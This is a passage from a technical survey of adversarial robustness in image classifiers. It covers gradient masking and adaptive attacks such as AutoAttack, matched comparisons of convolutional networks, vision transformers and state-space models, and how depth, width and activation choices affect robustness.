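$$L_{\mathrm{MMC}}=\tfrac12\|g(x)-\mu_y\|_2 .$$

The classifier then picks the nearest centre. Its designers originally evaluated it by running PGD on the cross-entropy, with the negative distances as logits. Tramèr's team noticed that the largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, a gap as large as the one in the last row of the logit example. They first divided the logits by a constant, which lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%. They then minimised the squared distance to each wrong class's centre directly, which lowered robust accuracy to less than 0.5% at a budget of 0.031.

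These results don't show that every sparse activation or centre-based loss is useless. Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of the techniques they attacked may improve robustness, but that showing this convincingly requires a strong adaptive evaluation.

### AutoAttack and random classifiers

AutoAttack reduces the risk of masking by combining attacks that tend to fail in different circumstances. Its two versions of PGD, called Auto-PGD, start with a step of twice the budget, halve it when progress stalls, and continue from the best point so far. One of them avoids the problem of large logits by replacing the cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

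$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, this is −2/4 = −0.5. For 500, 300 and 100, it is −200/400, also −0.5, so multiplying the logits cannot hide the gradient. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

FAB aims at the same nine classes, and the gradient-free Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

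Croce and Hein's results for individual attacks on CIFAR-10 show why combining attacks helps. The budget was 8/255, except for k-WTA, where it was a nearly identical 0.031.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's group | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% | 68.7% |
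| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| k-WTA activation | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

The three gradient-based attacks give robust accuracies within half a percentage point of each other on the network from Mądry's group. However, changing only the attacker's loss lowers robust accuracy on the Max-Mahalanobis network from 89.48% to zero. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of 49 deterministic networks, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

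AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times on the k-WTA network instead of running it once, robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

For classifiers with random forward passes, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step. They omitted FAB because it returns images very close to the boundary between two classes, where a small random variation in the network can undo the misclassification. They kept Square Attack but modified it to judge each change by the average of 20 passes. The rand setting in the released software also omits Square Attack and runs only the two Auto-PGD attacks, so it provides no gradient-free result to compare with the gradient-based ones.

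Averaging gradients doesn't solve every problem with randomness. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAttackFix*, point out that AutoAttack counts an attack as successful after a single evaluation, so it may return an image that fooled the network once by luck and that the network classifies correctly on the next pass. Randomised ensembles, which choose among several networks at random, need more than a change in how the attack selects images. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* presents an attack designed for them that succeeds in cases where adaptive PGD fails.

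### Warning signs and their limits

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking:

- A single-step attack works better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack, which uses no gradients of the target network, works better than a white-box attack.
- Some images survive even when the budget is unlimited.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
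- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign, a black-box attack outperforming a white-box one, before anyone broke the defense. Its reported accuracy was 80% under the white-box attack but 67% under a transfer attack, which uses adversarial examples made for another network. Another example is the success of Square Attack, which is also black-box, against k-WTA.

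A defence based on error-correcting codes showed the third sign, with nearly 40% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. That budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must give all of them the same class, so with ten equally common classes it can get at most 10% right. The designers had cited the decline in accuracy as evidence against masking, but Tramèr's team saw it as evidence of masking because accuracy remained so far above zero. Their attack reduced robust accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from 57% to under 5%.

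A classifier can pass all these tests and still be vulnerable, because the tests only compare attacks that someone has tried, and those attacks may all miss the same adversarial examples. An attack that reduces accuracy to zero at an unlimited budget can find very large perturbations, but it may still miss the small ones within 8/255. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

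One of the thirteen defences detected adversarial examples by adding noise to the image and measuring how the logits changed. Tramèr's team found no clear red flags in the defence's evaluation, which reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Their adapted attack fooled the classifier every time and was never detected. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that the items in its checklist are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation.

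Surviving a serious adaptive attack is better evidence of robustness, though not proof. *Keep It Real* (2025) compares defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification. One of them, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used its own gradients but collapsed under black-box attacks and BPDA. Two others, which produce more realistic reconstructions, lost only a little accuracy under the adaptive attacks.

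### Spiking networks and local learning

Spiking neural networks pass short pulses between units instead of continuous values. A unit fires when its input crosses a threshold. This sudden jump has no useful gradient, so training and attacks both use a smooth substitute called a surrogate gradient. The choice of surrogate affects the measured robustness. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that an attack can be ineffective if it reuses the training surrogate, and reports experiments that try several surrogates for each image.

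Jiang and Zhang (2022), in *Adversarial Defense via Neural Oscillation inspired Gradient Masking*, deliberately used this weakness as a defence. They trained a ResNet-18 whose units had random oscillations, then kept its weights and replaced the oscillations with a sine function that produced similar outputs. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed (92.59% to 92.35%), but accuracy under five-step PGD at 8/255 rose from 21.7% to 57.1%. Since the two networks have the same weights and nearly the same outputs, much of this rise probably comes from their different gradients.

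The training rule can also hide the gradient. Lin and Sengupta (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, studied local learning rules as alternatives to backpropagation. Backpropagation, the standard method, computes how each weight affects the loss by sending the error backwards through the network's own weights. The local rules use fixed random matrices instead, which needs fewer computing resources and is closer to biology. An attack that uses the same backward path gets a gradient distorted by those matrices.

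To test this explanation, Lin and Sengupta replaced the weights in a small convolutional network's backward pass with random matrices, one layer at a time. The single-step attack became weaker with each replacement, up to four layers. They then designed a hybrid attack that copies the trained weights into a network with the same architecture, computes the gradient there by ordinary backpropagation, and uses the resulting images against the original network.

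On two image datasets and one set of event-camera recordings, locally trained networks seemed more robust to the usual attacks than networks trained by backpropagation. The hybrid attack was stronger on all three, and Lin and Sengupta concluded that the apparent advantage was largely an artefact. They used only single-step attacks and three-step PGD, so even the lower robustness they measured under the hybrid attack may be an overestimate. The random matrices are not part of the architecture that classifies the image or of the loss, so masking can distort a comparison even between networks that share both.

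### Adapting the attack to each combination

In a crossed experiment, each combination of architecture and loss is one cell of a table. If the attack fails in only one cell, the result can look like an interaction between architecture and loss. Suppose the true robust accuracies are those below, but the attack measures 65% for the new architecture with the new loss.

| | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|
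| Old architecture | 45% | 47% |
| New architecture | 48% | 50% (measured as 65%) |

The new loss actually adds 2 points with either architecture, but its measured gain is 2 points with the old architecture and 17 with the new one, a false interaction of 15 points.

Familiar methods also need checking. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, cites work by Li and colleagues that traced overestimates of TRADES's robustness to masking at certain hyperparameter settings. An attack that worked on TRADES in one cell may therefore fail in another cell with different hyperparameters.

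Researchers should put about as much effort into adapting attacks to the baseline as to the new method. Otherwise the less carefully attacked network will look more robust. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated, but *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures how well language models can write them without help.

Researchers should also check that every adversarial image stays within the perturbation budget. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) corrected an earlier version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* because a bug had allowed perturbations ten times too large. The corrected attack still lowered robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

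A fair comparison therefore attacks every cell with a common set of strong attacks and at least one adapted to that cell, including its activation function, logits, randomness and training rule. For architecture $a$ and loss $\ell$, the figure to compare is

$$\hat R_{a,\ell}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{A\in\mathcal A_{a,\ell}}\mathbf 1\big[\text{the classifier is right on }A(x_i)\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of test images and $\mathcal A_{a,\ell}$ is the set of attacks on that cell. An image counts only if it survives every attack, so this is the lowest robust accuracy that the attacks together can establish.

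## Matched comparisons of convolutional networks and transformers

In 2021, several groups reported that vision transformers resist adversarial attacks better than convolutional networks. But the networks they compared also differed in size and training. When other researchers retrained both kinds of network under more closely matched conditions, most of the advantage against ℓ∞ attacks disappeared. Later experiments traced much of the remaining advantage to small components, such as the activation function and the first few layers.

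### The claims of 2021

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, ran AutoAttack on networks with standard training and found that transformers were the most robust. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reached the same conclusion using 1,000 ImageNet images, for both plain ViTs and hybrids that add convolutions. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, made the milder claim that ViTs are generally at least as robust as ResNets if pretrained on a large enough dataset.

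Bai and colleagues pointed out that in earlier comparisons of a transformer with a ResNet-50, the transformer was often more than three times as large and was trained differently. It might have been more robust because of its self-attention, its size or its training.

The transformer's advantage also depended on a very small perturbation budget. Bai's team repeated the test with DeiT-S, a vision transformer about the same size as ResNet-50 that needs no training data beyond ImageNet. After standard training, DeiT-S had a clean accuracy of 76.8%, against 76.9% for ResNet-50. Under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, accuracy was 22.1% for DeiT-S and 17.8% for ResNet-50. That budget is about a quarter of the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. At the usual budget of 4/255, about 16 times as large, both networks had 0% accuracy.

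### ResNet-50 against DeiT-S

Bai's team then trained both networks adversarially on ImageNet for 100 epochs, with one PGD step per image and a maximum perturbation of 4/255. They also trained a second ResNet-50 that used GELU, the activation function of DeiT-S, instead of ReLU.

| Network | Activation | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
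| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

Under AutoAttack, ResNet-50 trailed the transformer by about nine points when it used ReLU but matched it when it used GELU. Anyone who compared only the ReLU version with the transformer would have attributed the gap to self-attention.

The paper's abstract attributes the tie to transformers' "training recipes", but the experiment shows that one component, the activation function, accounted for the gap, and that a network without self-attention could match DeiT-S. Because the activation function is part of the architecture, the experiment doesn't show that architecture is irrelevant.

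The tie to within 0.01 points is partly luck. Two later papers report the robust accuracy of the same two trained networks under AutoAttack, using smaller sets of images. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022) reports 36.7% for ResNet-50 and 35.6% for DeiT-S on 1,000 images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) reports 35.54% for ResNet-50 and 36.56% for DeiT-S on 5,000. The order reversed, but the standard error of each figure is about 1.5 points with 1,000 images and 0.7 with 5,000, so neither result contradicts a tie.

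Bai's team traced a gap under patch attacks to a different cause, the training recipe. These attacks can change a small region of an image by any amount, and the team's version pasted up to four textured patches over at most 10% of each image. After standard training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. But DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one training image into another. ResNet-50 reached 49.1% when trained with CutMix, and 52.4% with CutMix and RandAug, which applies random distortions.

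Neither network is robust to every patch attack. Croce and Hein optimised the content of a single 16 × 16 pixel patch and searched for the best place to put it. This reduced the accuracy of DeiT-S with standard training to 0.0% and that of ResNet-50 to 1.2%. An earlier study had reported 6.25% and 24.00%, which made the transformer look much more vulnerable.

### The problem of a shared recipe

Bai's team matched network size, the number of epochs and the training attack, but used each network's own optimiser, learning-rate schedule and augmentation. They trained ResNet-50 using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, three sudden cuts in the learning rate and no strong augmentation. They trained DeiT-S using AdamW (which adapts the step size for each weight), a smooth cosine schedule and three strong augmentations (RandAug, CutMix and MixUp, which blends pairs of images).

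The team had a good reason not to require identical settings. When they first added adversarial training to the usual DeiT-S recipe, the network's robust accuracy was only about 4% against five-step PGD. They concluded that images with both strong augmentation and adversarial perturbations were too hard to learn from. When they instead increased augmentation strength gradually over the first ten epochs, robust accuracy rose to about 44%. The architecture and loss were the same in both runs, so the first run alone would have made transformers look far less robust than convolutional networks.

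The team also tried swapping the recipes. The next table gives accuracy under 100-step PGD.

| | ResNet-50's recipe | DeiT-S's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40.27% (with GELU) | collapsed or unstable |
| DeiT-S | 31.9% | 40.32% |

For the top right cell, Bai's team tried AdamW and the strong augmentations separately on ResNet-50. AdamW made training collapse, and the augmentations made it very unstable. DeiT-S did train with the ResNet recipe, but it lost 8.4 points of robust accuracy and 6.6 of clean accuracy. The team attributed these losses to transformers overfitting without strong augmentation and to SGD handling the gradients in attention layers badly because they vary so much in size.

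A comparison with identical settings could therefore favour either family. With the ResNet recipe, the convolutional network wins by more than eight points, and with the DeiT recipe it hardly trains at all. If $R(a,r)$ is the robust accuracy of architecture $a$ with recipe $r$, a fairer quantity is

$$\max_r R(\text{transformer},r)-\max_r R(\text{convolutional},r),$$

which compares each family at its best. Researchers can only estimate it, because they never try every recipe, and the estimate favours whichever family they tune harder.

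Later work showed that neither recipe was close to the best. Singh's group trained a ViT-S, which has the same size and type as DeiT-S, to 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, about eight points above Bai's transformer. They started adversarial training from a network that had already completed standard training on ImageNet, which let small networks use heavy augmentation from the first epoch. Without this pretraining, they failed to train a ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation, so the difficulty was not limited to transformers. Croce and Hein had no trouble training a ResNet-50 adversarially with AdamW when they started from weights from standard training.

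### From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt

ConvNeXt's designers began with a ResNet and gradually made it more like a transformer. Croce and Hein followed the same steps and measured robustness at each one. They trained each version as an ordinary classifier and then adversarially for 16 epochs at 4/255, with the same optimiser and nearly the same settings. They tested robustness on 1,000 images with AutoAttack's two PGD variants, and also measured robustness to ℓ2 perturbations, which they had not used in training.

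The stage ratio is the number of blocks in each of the network's four stages. A depth-wise convolution filters each channel of the image features separately, which requires fewer parameters, so the researchers made the layers wider. A patch stem replaces the first layer with one that cuts the image into non-overlapping squares, as a ViT does. Layer Scale multiplies the output of each block by learned factors.

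| Network | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| with ConvNeXt's stage ratio | 62.0% | 27.5% | 18.5% |
| with GELU | 61.8% | 29.6% | 13.6% |
| with wider depth-wise convolutions | 63.0% | 28.5% | 19.6% |
| with a patch stem | 61.4% | 27.4% | 35.4% |
| with a patch stem and GELU | 64.4% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| with a patch stem, GELU and wider depth-wise convolutions | 64.6% | 35.0% | 38.2% |
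| ConvNeXt-T, but no Layer Scale | 65.2% | 36.5% | 36.7% |
| Complete ConvNeXt-T | 65.2% | 37.9% | 29.5% |

ConvNeXt-T was 9.8 points more robust than ResNet-50 at the trained budget, and no single change accounts for much of that. GELU alone added 1.5 points and the patch stem alone took away 0.7, so together they should have added 0.8. They added 5.3. The difference is an interaction of

$$33.4-29.6-27.4+28.1=4.5\ \text{points}.$$

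With only 1,000 test images, differences of a point or two in this table could be noise. The interaction is larger, but it is calculated from four uncertain figures, so it needs confirmation.

GELU helped much less here than in Bai's experiment, where it added nine points to the same network at the same budget. The two training recipes differed in optimiser, length and starting weights, so even a carefully matched estimate of one component's effect may not carry over to another recipe.

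Croce and Hein also trained three of the networks for 100 epochs. ResNet-50 with GELU reached 36.7%, the version with all three changes reached 44.0%, and ConvNeXt-T reached 46.2%. The two better networks borrow ideas from transformers, but neither uses self-attention. Both beat Bai's DeiT-S, which reached 35.6%, but DeiT-S was trained with an older recipe, so their lead is not a fair comparison of convolutional networks and transformers.

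### Stems and self-attention

Singh's group compared ConvNeXt and ViT under more closely matched training. They also included an isotropic ConvNeXt, which has the layout of a ViT but uses depth-wise convolutions instead of self-attention. The isotropic ConvNeXt-S has 22.3 million parameters and the ViT-S has 22.1 million, so this pair comes close to isolating the effect of attention. ConvNeXt-T is a little larger, with 28.6 million.

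They trained each network with a patch stem and with a convolutional stem, which shrinks the image through several small overlapping convolutions. They then improved the training scheme for each of these six networks in three steps. The table shows robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, and each row includes the improvements from the rows above it.

| Training scheme | ConvNeXt-T, patch stem | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, patch stem | ViT-S, patch stem | ConvNeXt-T, conv. stem | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, conv. stem | ViT-S, conv. stem |
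|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 31.7% | 31.8% | 37.6% | 33.5% | 34.4% |
| Start from an ordinary trained network | 41.6% | 38.9% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 41.8% | 44.3% |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 38.5% | 39.2% | 47.5% | 42.1% | 44.0% |
| 300 epochs | 48.6% | 44.2% | 44.0% | 49.5% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

Replacing convolutions with self-attention changed robust accuracy by at most 0.7 points with a patch stem and raised it by 0.9 to 2.5 points with a convolutional stem. The training scheme had a far larger effect, with every network gaining at least 11 points from the first row to the last.

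The choice of scheme even changed which family was more robust. ConvNeXt-T beat ViT-S in seven of the eight pairings. In the eighth, which used convolutional stems, pretrained weights and light augmentation, ViT-S led by 2.1 points, so a paper that used only that scheme could have correctly reported that the transformer was more robust.

The convolutional stem added between 2.6 and 5.2 points to ViT-S but at most one point to ConvNeXt-T. Part of the gain in the lower three rows may come from extra training. No pretrained networks with the new stem existed, so Singh's group started with weights from the patch-stem versions and ran another 100 epochs of standard training. The first row, where the stem added 2.6 points to ViT-S, did not involve this extra training.

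The Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B on RobustBench that differed by only 0.34 points were also both trained for 300 epochs with three attack steps.

### Unseen budgets

Transformers kept a clearer advantage against types of perturbation not used in training. Croce and Hein tested the two networks that had tied in Bai's comparison. With an ℓ2 budget of 2, ResNet-50 had 15.4% accuracy and DeiT-S had 40.1%. With an ℓ1 budget of 75, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, ResNet-50 had 3.1% and DeiT-S had 21.5%.

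Training against one norm need not protect against another, because they permit different changes. An image $x$ with $d$ values satisfies

$$\|x\|_\infty\le\|x\|_2\le\sqrt d\,\|x\|_\infty .$$

A 224 × 224 ImageNet crop has 150,528 values, so $\sqrt d$ is about 388. An ℓ∞ attack that moves every value by 4/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. An ℓ2 attack has a budget of 2, but it can concentrate the change on a few values and move each much further than 4/255.

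The stem seems to explain most of the transformers' advantage here. In the step-by-step experiment, a patch stem alone raised ResNet-50's ℓ2 robustness from 16.7% to 35.4%. Croce and Hein suggest that working on separate patches acts like reducing $d$, which brings the two norms closer together. In the longest runs by Singh's group, the convolutional stem raised ℓ2 robustness further, to 48.4% for ConvNeXt-T, 49.2% for the isotropic ConvNeXt and 50.4% for ViT-S. The small convolutions in this stem overlap, so the patch explanation doesn't obviously apply, and Singh's group leaves the cause open.

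In larger networks, a gap remained even with the same type of stem. Singh's group trained a ConvNeXt-B and a ViT-B, both with convolutional stems, for 250 epochs with two attack steps.

| Network | ℓ∞, 4/255 (trained) | ℓ2, 2 (unseen) | ℓ1, 75 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 56.14% | 49.12% | 23.34% |
| ViT-B | 54.66% | 56.30% | 32.06% |

The convolutional network was 1.5 points better at the budget used in training, but the transformer was seven to nine points better at the other two. Singh's group concluded that neither architecture was clearly better. Someone who expects unknown kinds of attack has reason to prefer this ViT-B, even though it would rank lower on a leaderboard for ℓ∞ robustness.

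### State-space and hybrid networks

State-space networks are a newer alternative to both families. They read an image as a sequence and carry a hidden state $x_k$ from one element $u_k$ to the next. In the basic form,

$$x_k=\bar A x_{k-1}+\bar B u_k,\qquad y_k=\bar C x_k,$$

where $y_k$ is the output and the matrices are learned. Mamba, a well-known version, lets some of these matrices depend on the input.

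The first robustness claims for state-space networks resemble the early ones for transformers. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) reports that VMamba, one such network, was generally more robust than Swin when an attacker could alter only certain patches. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) attacked networks that had standard training, using perturbations of size 8/255. Under a single-step attack, the smallest VMamba kept 42.90% accuracy, against 28.86% for the smallest Swin. Among the largest versions, Swin did better, with 54.76% against VMamba's 51.24%. Under 20 steps of PGD, almost every network fell to nearly zero, so the single-step figures are weak evidence of true robustness.

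Malik's team also fine-tuned the networks with TRADES. VMamba did best and ViT worst on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, but ViT did better than VMamba on the much smaller images of CIFAR-10. The networks were not closely matched, since the smallest ViT started with a clean ImageNet accuracy of 75.35% and the smallest VMamba with 82.28%.

Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, ran a better-controlled experiment. They trained five state-space networks on CIFAR-10 with the same depth, width, optimiser and number of epochs, and a perturbation budget of 0.031. One of the five, Mega, is a hybrid that adds attention. The table shows the results for all five under ten-step PGD and AutoAttack, after ordinary adversarial training and after TRADES.

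| Network | Adversarial training: PGD | Adversarial training: AutoAttack | TRADES: PGD | TRADES: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 36.19% | 30.90% | 36.00% | 30.55% |
| DSS | 37.31% | 31.65% | 37.44% | 32.55% |
| S5 | 31.49% | 28.89% | 31.34% | 26.56% |
| Mamba | 35.98% | 33.07% | 34.84% | 29.87% |
| Mega (with attention) | 40.53% | 25.79% | 43.65% | 37.50% |

Qi's team concluded that only attention substantially improved both clean and robust accuracy. The PGD results support this, but under AutoAttack, Mega ranks first when trained with TRADES and last with ordinary adversarial training. With ordinary adversarial training, its accuracy falls from 40.53% under PGD to 25.79% under AutoAttack, which suggests that it learned to resist the PGD attack used in training without becoming equally robust to others. The team also chose each network's best checkpoint by its PGD accuracy on the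 test images, which favours networks that resist PGD better than other attacks.

### Where the question stands

In matched experiments, good convolutional networks and good transformers differ by a few percentage points of robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget used in training, and either family can lead, depending on the stem and the training recipe. The evidence that transformers are more robust is stronger for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which were not used in training. Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly added surveys, theory and new hybrids, so these conclusions still rest largely on experiments from 2021 to 2023.

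In *Beyond Accuracy*, the largest recent survey, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 public ImageNet models. They scored robustness as accuracy under two gradient-based attacks divided by clean accuracy. In one comparison, they paired transformers with convolutional networks from 2020 or later whose parameter counts differed by less than a million. The transformers averaged 0.20 and the convolutional networks 0.11, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers urge caution because they could not control the training. In another comparison, a modern training procedure of 600 epochs raised the average from 0.12 to 0.47 for the same architectures. That procedure also used a different loss, so the increase could come from the loss, the other training changes, or both.

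The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) agrees that early claims often rested on unfair comparisons, and adds that transformers are more fragile during adversarial training. Other accounts misreport the main experiment. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) wrongly attributes the tie between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S to AdamW and strong augmentation, the two changes that had disrupted ResNet-50's adversarial training. The original abstract is worded in a way that makes this mistake easy to make.

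Some newer work still favours transformers, but on different evidence. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) ranks several of them above convolutional networks by a measure of how much a network relies on robust features, such as coarse patterns, rather than by accuracy under attack. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) objects that earlier comparisons measured performance differences without analysing what attention does during adversarial training.

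New hybrid networks also change several things at once. HyCAS, the network in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), combines convolutions with random attention noise, an unusual activation function and a limit on how much the output can change when the input changes. Higher robust accuracy for the whole network would not show which of these helped.

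Training mismatches also persist among robust networks from public collections. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) uses four ImageNet networks, all trained against three-step PGD at 4/255. Its ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and strong augmentation, while its ResNet-101 had a shorter schedule with SGD. The paper discloses these differences, which could explain a gap between the ResNet and the other three.

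## Matched comparisons of depth, width, activation and block design

A convolutional network and a transformer differ in so many components that even a fair comparison does not show which components affect robustness. Researchers have therefore also taken a single network, usually a ResNet or WideResNet, and changed one component at a time while keeping the loss and training recipe fixed.

### Depth and width

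WRN-34-10 has three stages of five residual blocks, with two convolutions per block. From stage to stage, the feature maps shrink from 32 × 32 to 16 × 16 and 8 × 8, while the number of filters per layer doubles from 160 to 320 and 640. Huang and colleagues tried every combination of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage, which gives 5³ = 125 networks. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD at 8/255 and tested it with 20-step PGD.

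More parameters did not reliably make a network more robust. Some networks with over 80 million parameters were less robust than some with 20 million, and networks with about 20 million differed by about 6 points. The five most robust networks had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and 22 million parameters, about half as many as the standard network, which ranked 45th. When Huang's team changed one stage of the standard network at a time, removing blocks lowered robust accuracy in the first two stages and raised it in the last.

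Parameter count is a poor measure of computation here. A last-stage block has about 7.4 million weights and a first-stage block only 0.46 million, but both need about 470 million multiplications per image because the network applies the first-stage weights at 16 times as many positions. The best network has half the parameters of the standard one, but it has 17 blocks instead of 15 and needs about 14% more computation. Its advantage could therefore come from the extra computation in the early stages.

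The experiments on width make that explanation less likely. Huang's team kept five blocks per stage and cut the last stage's width factor from 10 to 4, which reduces parameters and computation. The narrower network, with 17 million parameters, raised robust accuracy under PGD from about 52% to 54.99%. Scaling it up to 68 million parameters added only 0.36 points. But removing the last stage entirely made the standard network 2 points worse.

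The gain from narrowing the last stage is smaller under a stronger attack. Of two larger networks of nearly equal size, the one with the narrower last stage was 2.26 points more accurate under PGD but 0.85 points more accurate under AutoAttack. The same change raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.81 points for VGG-11, an older convolutional network without shortcuts, and by 0.20 points for DenseNet-121, whose layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers. Each of these differences could be due to chance, but accuracy was higher with the narrower last stage in every case. The 6-point spread in the depth grid was measured only with PGD, so it may overstate the effect of depth.

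### The Lipschitz bound

Huang's team explained their results with the Lipschitz constant, the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for every pair of images. If $L$ is small, a small change to the image can change the class scores only slightly. For a network of $n$ layers, where layer $j$ has $h_j$ units and independent Gaussian weights with standard deviation $\sigma_j$, they proved that the expected Lipschitz constant is at most

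$$\prod_{j=1}^{n}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j .$$

The proof starts from the fact that a layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix. ReLU never stretches a difference, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' largest singular values. A theorem about random matrices then limits the average largest singular value of each layer to the factor in the formula. This factor is 50.6σ for a layer with 640 inputs and 640 outputs, and 35.8σ for one with 320 of each. A version of the formula for convolutions also includes the size of the feature map.

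The bound seems to imply that wider layers make a network more sensitive, but this assumes that σ stays the same as the width changes. The usual initialisation for ReLU networks sets $\sigma_j=\sqrt{2/h_{j-1}}$, so wider layers start with smaller weights. For layers of equal width $h$, each factor becomes

$$2\sqrt h\cdot\sqrt{2/h}=2\sqrt2\approx2.83,$$

whatever the width. Under this initialisation, the bound grows with depth, reaching 32,768 for ten layers, but not with width.

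Even where the bound grows, it may not describe a trained network. A network reaches the bound only if the direction each layer stretches most lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most. Training also adjusts all the layers together to fit the same images, so their weights are no longer independent. Huang's team plotted the weights of a trained network to check that they looked Gaussian, but weights can look Gaussian without being independent. A larger Lipschitz constant also need not mean less robustness, since multiplying all the logits by 10 makes $L$ ten times larger without changing any prediction.

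Measurements on trained networks also did not match the theory. Huang's team attacked each test image and measured sensitivity as the largest change in output divided by the change in input. According to the bound, narrowing any stage should reduce this sensitivity. Narrowing the first stage reduced that stage's sensitivity but not the whole network's. Narrowing the second stage made the whole network less sensitive but not more robust. Only narrowing the last stage made the network both less sensitive and more robust. The team conjectured that this is because the last stage is closest to the output, but the bound multiplies the contributions of all layers and so doesn't explain why the last stage would be different.

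### Input size and gradients at initialisation

A different theoretical result suggests that depth and width hardly matter before training. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, start from the fact that a small ℓ∞ attack with budget ε can raise the loss by about

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_xL\|_1=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

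where $d$ is the number of values in the image.

A single unit connected to all $d$ input values needs initial weights with a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$ to keep its output at a steady scale. The attacker can push every value in the harmful direction, so the effects add up to about $d\times1/\sqrt d=\sqrt d$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth occurs in ReLU networks made of fully connected and convolutional layers, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. A wider network has more paths from the image to the output, but the smaller initial weights along each path cancel this out. An ImageNet crop has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the sum should be about seven times as large.

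The theorem predicts that untrained networks are more vulnerable on larger images, and that changing their depth or width makes little difference. It does not predict which of two trained networks will be more robust. It also does not cover networks with shortcut connections, such as ResNets and WideResNets, and average pooling makes the gradients smaller than predicted.

At initialisation, the gradients of almost all architectures grow with $\sqrt d$. To test whether this growth persists after training, Simon-Gabriel's team enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 × 256 pixels by copying pixels, and trained similar convolutional networks with equal numbers of parameters. The gradients still grew with $\sqrt d$ after standard training. Adversarial training weakened this dependence and, when strong enough, removed it.

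### Smooth activations

The derivative of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero. Adversarial training uses gradients both to perturb the images and to update the weights, and Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, argue that the jump harms both steps. A smooth alternative is parametric softplus,

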